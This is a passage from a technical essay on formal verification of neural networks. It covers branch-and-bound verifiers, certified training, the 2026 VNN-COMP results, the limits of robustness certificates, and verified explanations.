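With its other improvements, BaDNB needed 10.5 seconds on that network, compared with 546 for ERAN, an earlier tool. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim of a fifty-fold speed-up. The gain was smaller on the other networks. On the smallest, BaDNB was 2.6 times as fast as ERAN but timed out slightly more often, on 7% of properties compared with 5%. On two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 units, it took 211 and 667 seconds on average, compared with 1,314 and 1,461 for its Gurobi-based predecessor,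 but left 5% and 14% of the properties undecided after an hour.

Triangle relaxations also have a limit that no solver can overcome, often called the convex barrier. Take a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. Their sum lies in $[-2, 2]$, and when the sum is 0, the triangle allows an output of up to 1. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, for example, the true output is 0. A tighter relaxation, which treats the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, allows only 0 at this point, but the number of constraints it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

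De Palma and his co-authors developed two solvers for this relaxation that handle its constraints a few at a time. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training* (De Palma, 2023), he reports that his solvers for both relaxations are much faster than off-the-shelf ones. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) say in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* that verifiers with such tighter relaxations do well on harder properties of medium-sized networks. For easier properties, the extra time per case is less likely to be worthwhile.

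The 2022 paper returned to the triangle relaxation, with bounds from β-CROWN, another group's solver. It also introduced a branching rule called UPB, which needs less computation than BaDNB's rule because it doesn't compute new bounds before every split. UPB reuses numbers from the last bounding step to estimate how much the top edge of each unit's triangle loosens the bound, then splits the unit with the largest estimate. On a network trained for a radius of 2/255, verification took 113 seconds on average with UPB, 128 with BaDNB's rule and 216 with an older rule. At 8/255, UPB's gain over BaDNB's rule was marginal, with times of 237, 243 and 304 seconds.

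### Why faster verifiers are not enough

If each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, a fifty-fold speed-up allows fewer than six more splits in the same time. Real searches rarely hit this worst case, but this growth is why De Palma and his co-authors also tried to change the network.

Their 2022 training method, IBP-R, does this directly. It trains on attacks at 1.6 or more times the target radius, so that the margin is large. It also penalizes the area of each unit's triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2}(-l)u$, with $l$ and $u$ from IBP. The area is zero once a unit's input can no longer change sign, and such a unit never needs a split. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 61.97% certified accuracy. This matched COLT, a more complicated method that trains in stages, in less than a third of the training time. At 8/255 it reached only 27.87%, while IBP training on a much larger network had reached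 34.42%. Expressive losses have since done better at both radii.

In *Neural network verification*, an undated talk at Oxford, De Palma called specialised network design "crucial to meaningfully scale verification to even moderate network sizes". By "design" he seems to mean mainly training, since the remark comes in his description of certified training. The best evidence for his claim is in his 2026 paper, where the same verifier certified most CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 for the student and almost none for its adversarially trained teacher.

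### What the 2026 competition adds

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020 and now runs them all on cloud machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 13 tools competed in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like BaDNB, it combines branch-and-bound with fast bounds computed on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

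| Problem | Network | Inputs that may vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 parameters | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images show the requested distance | 500,000–68 million parameters | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Robustness on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

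The collision-avoidance networks date from 2017 and have 300 units each. At the time, some of their properties took days to check and some checks never finished. Three tools now settle each property within two minutes. The competition also includes VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but parameter counts overstate how far verification scales. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, and the 68-million-parameter image generators have just five inputs. Small changes to a few inputs leave most ReLUs fixed as active or inactive, and with so few inputs a verifier can also split the input range.

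The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence about ordinary image robustness. These networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, far more than CNN-7, and the tools had only 100 seconds per image. The proposers had also removed the easier images, which CROWN could verify alone. But they had trained the networks with CROWN bounds, which fits De Palma's argument. Transformers are much further behind. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, described the field's progress as covering "small-to-medium-sized neural networks", which still seems right for robustness to changes in every pixel.

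The range of properties has grown faster than the size of the networks. Competition problems include the stability of controllers and whether a prediction moves in the right direction when an input rises. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, add video classifiers, graph networks, fairness and changes to the network's own weights. In one test, they allowed for rounding errors in one layer of a digit classifier, as large as those caused by 8-bit storage, and verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. For networks with too many undecided units, their tool offers a sampling mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

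The most direct test of De Palma's argument is a new benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, one of the expressive losses, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. One of them, a CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reached 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy, both higher than De Palma's 2026 student. Training for verification makes a large difference here. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for this CNN-7, while roughly 72% of images for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher are neither verified nor successfully attacked.

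But it does not make verification easy. Across the six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 images of varied difficulty, including 18 that had timed out before. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, proving 27 robust and finding counterexamples for 11. A baseline tool that runs an attack and computes CROWN bounds without splitting also found 11 counterexamples but proved no images robust. So even when networks are trained for verification, verifying them still depends on branch-and-bound.

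Slow verification can also make it unclear which network is more robust. Kaulen's wider version of CNN-7 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but verification timed out on 14.33% of the images. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but finding out would require a faster verifier.

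## What a formal guarantee does and does not cover

A robustness proof, or certificate, shows that one network classifies one image correctly under every change in one permitted set. Retraining the network, changing the image or enlarging the permitted set requires a new proof.

### The argument from safety-critical use

The case for such proofs starts from the history of defences that later attacks broke. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who are mostly critical of certification, describe the same history in *Position*. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, seemed to stop those until new attacks broke it too.

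The next premise is that testing a model against a set of attacks cannot rule out attacks outside that set, and an attacker needs only one that succeeds. The last premise is that this uncertainty is unacceptable for some uses. De Palma names adversarial examples as an obstacle to using deep learning in safety-critical applications, and a proof that holds for every attack would remove that obstacle.

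The first two premises are well supported. The last depends on whether tiny, deliberate pixel changes are a serious danger in the given application. A car's camera has to work in fog and glare every day, and an attacker who can edit every pixel of its feed can probably do more harm than by changing each one by two brightness steps. De Palma's thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training*, also lists fairness, privacy and explainability among the concerns about deep learning, and a robustness proof addresses none of these.

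De Palma and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper on empirical robustness that robustness to strong attack suites "is understood to be sufficient for many practical use-cases", and they keep the demand for proof for safety-critical ones. That seems right, but formal guarantees do not give safety-critical users very much yet. De Palma's 2026 student network has no proof of robustness for 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, so a developer would still need a way to handle those images, such as passing them to a person.

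### Images outside the test set

A certified accuracy of 64.60% means that a verifier completed proofs for 6,460 of 10,000 test images. It should succeed on a similar share of new images from the same source, give or take about one percentage point for sampling error. The figure is of little use for predicting results on images from other sources. De Palma and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper's ethics statement that good results on standard vision datasets may not carry over to other data.

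A developer could instead run a verifier on each new image as it arrives. This is practical with IBP, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but a complete verifier can take minutes. Because nobody knows the correct class of a new image, the verifier can prove only that the network's prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong.

Cullen and colleagues base their main objection on a hypothetical classifier that gives every input the same class. Its prediction never changes, so every input gets a certificate, but the certificates are useless. How much this matters depends on what certification requires. Certified accuracy in De Palma's training papers also requires the prediction to be correct, so a constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If certification requires only an unchanged prediction, as it must in deployment, the same classifier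 scores 100%.

They also argue that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has already attacked the image. This objection holds only for changes larger than $\epsilon$, which can push an image so far into the wrong class that the verifier certifies the altered image. Suppose instead that an attacker changes an image $x$ into $x'$ without moving any pixel by more than $\epsilon$, and the verifier proves that the prediction is constant within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. The original $x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, so the network gives both images the same class, and if that class is wrong, it was wrong before the attack.

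Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates will become "security theater", because people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions. They accept that partial protection is still protection, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and it is a stronger objection to careless descriptions of certificates than to the proofs.

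A robustness proof works equally well for ethical and unethical systems. This matters because adversarial examples can also be used for good, as when someone alters their photographs so that a surveillance system cannot recognise them. In their ethics statement, De Palma and colleagues say that more robust networks may hinder such uses and so amplify the harm that unethical systems do. They weigh this against the benefit of defending ethical systems from unethical attackers, and foresee no immediate negative application.

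### Changes outside the permitted set

Shifting a picture of a black object on a white background by one pixel makes a change that a person would hardly notice, but pixels along the object's edge change by up to 255 brightness steps. A radius of 2/255 allows each pixel to change by only two. The shifted picture is therefore far outside the permitted set, and the proof does not guarantee that the network will classify it correctly. The same is true of most rotations. Cullen and colleagues give rotations and translations as examples of attacks that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover.

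The permitted set is a convenient approximation to "changes too small to notice", but it leaves out many such changes. At 8/255, it includes an image in which all 3,072 values have moved by eight steps and excludes one in which a single value has moved by nine.

### Writing down what the network should do

A better specification would cover every input that the network will receive in use. This is hard because, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs, so people use small regions around the images in a dataset instead. Aircraft collision avoidance is easier to specify because the network's five inputs are physical measurements. Its engineers could write rules for it, such as that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft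 is directly ahead and approaching.

Verification tools create further problems. Robustness can be defined in one line, but specifying it for one image of a digit can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems. The format has no formally defined meaning, which makes it hard to check that a specification matches the intended property. Verifiers may also assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed program rounds its numbers, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program.

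Cordeiro and colleagues describe two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that address part of this problem. Users can write a property concisely, attach a dataset to it and have the language translate it for a verifier. Vehicle can also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system around it. Users still have to decide what counts as a correct answer on images outside the dataset.

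Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, a paper that De Palma co-wrote, accept that robustness is only a "partial specification". Their answer is to pick a task with an exact definition of correctness. In compressed sensing, one has to recover a list of $n$ numbers from fewer than $n$ measurements, which is possible when most of the numbers are zero. In their main experiments, exactly five numbers are non-zero, and each of those lies between a known minimum $\delta$ and 1. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each position, and the verifier has to prove, for every permitted list $x$, that

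$$x_i \ge \delta \implies z_i > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i = 0 \implies z_i < 0$$

The signs of the scores then show which numbers are non-zero, and solving a set of linear equations gives their values. For a list of 50 numbers, there are 2,118,760 ways to place the five non-zero ones. With branch-and-bound, the verifier can cover many of these placements at once.

It proved every network in these experiments fully correct, taking from seconds to hours. For lists of 30 numbers and 15 measurements, the researchers also found an input on which basis pursuit, a standard method, fails, though basis pursuit does not use the known minimum $\delta$. However, each new way of measuring needs a newly trained network and a new proof. The approach answers the specification objection for problems like this one, but it does not transfer to photographs, since nobody can write the corresponding two-line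 specification for "contains a cat".

### Verified explanations

Verifiers can also help explain a prediction. Many explanation methods use gradients to pick out the pixels that seem to matter, without any guarantee. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, look for a set of input features, such as pixels, that provably keeps the prediction the same when those features are fixed and all the others vary by up to $\epsilon$. The explanation is optimal if freeing any one of its features would let the prediction change. For a constant classifier, the optimal explanation is empty because none of the inputs matter.

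The basic algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It lets the current feature vary along with those already cleared, and runs the verifier. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, the algorithm clears the feature. If it finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds the feature to the explanation and fixes it at its original value from then on.

An optimal explanation requires one of these two results for every feature, and so a complete verifier. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call this assumption unrealistic, because large networks force time limits. Earlier algorithms treat a timeout like a counterexample and fix the feature. The new definition has three groups instead:

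- **Invariants** are features that can all vary together without changing the prediction, with a proof.
- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier has found a change of prediction.
- **Unknowns** are features on which the verifier ran out of time. They stay free to vary in later runs.

Suppose an input has three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which start at 0 and may each rise to 1. The margin of the predicted class is $1.5 - b - c$, but the network computes it in such a roundabout way that the verifier can prove robustness in time only if the minimum margin is at least 1. Pixel $a$ does not affect the margin, so it is an invariant. Letting $b$ vary as well lowers the minimum margin to 0.5, and the verifier times out.

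The standard method now fixes $b$ at 0. When it reaches $c$, the lowest margin is again 0.5 and the verifier times out, so the explanation contains $b$ and $c$ with no counterexample for either. The new method leaves $b$ free. When it reaches $c$, the verifier can set both pixels to 1, which gives a margin of $-0.5$. Pixel $c$ is therefore a counterfactual and $b$ is an unknown.

Something similar happens on CNN-7. The researchers took a network with certified training at 2/255 and computed explanations for three CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, with a limit of 60 seconds for each feature. These are the averages per image:

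| Method | Features in explanation | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| Unknowns left free | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

The explanations are almost the same size, but with the new definition FaVeX finds a concrete counterexample for 467 features and takes under two hours instead of seven. Both rows use this new algorithm, so the speedup comes from the definition. This is probably because a run ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample, whereas a timeout uses up the whole time limit.

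FaVeX also saves time by testing features in large batches first. It halves a batch when the proof fails, and switches to one feature at a time once a single feature fails. It can start branch-and-bound from the splits of the previous run, and it searches for counterexamples near the input that came closest to being one in that run, changing only the newly freed feature. With these steps, FaVeX computed standard explanations on small networks up to 16 times as fast as an earlier binary-search method. The steps helped less on CNN-7, where FaVeX was only about 5% faster on CIFAR-10 images than testing every feature in turn. Reusing splits brought little benefit in such a large network.

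The proof covers only changes to the invariants while the counterfactuals and unknowns keep their values, so a user who needs certainty has to treat the 266 unknowns as features that might change the prediction. The verifier found no counterexample when all the invariants and unknowns varied together. This is some evidence that the unknowns don't change the prediction, but it is weaker than a proof and about as strong as the evidence from a failed attack.

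The order in which features are tested can determine which are labelled unknowns and which counterfactuals, so De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban read too much into the labels when they describe unknowns as less important to the prediction than counterfactuals. In the three-pixel example, $b$ and $c$ have exactly the same effect, but testing $c$ first would make $c$ the unknown and $b$ the counterfactual. Ordering the CIFAR-10 features by a bound that takes less computation also raised the average number of counterfactuals from 467 to 513 and lowered the number of unknowns from 266 to 217.

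Unknowns are more useful for showing where further computation might help. If a longer run proved that all 266 unknowns could vary together with the invariants, the explanation would shrink from 733 features to 467 and be optimal.
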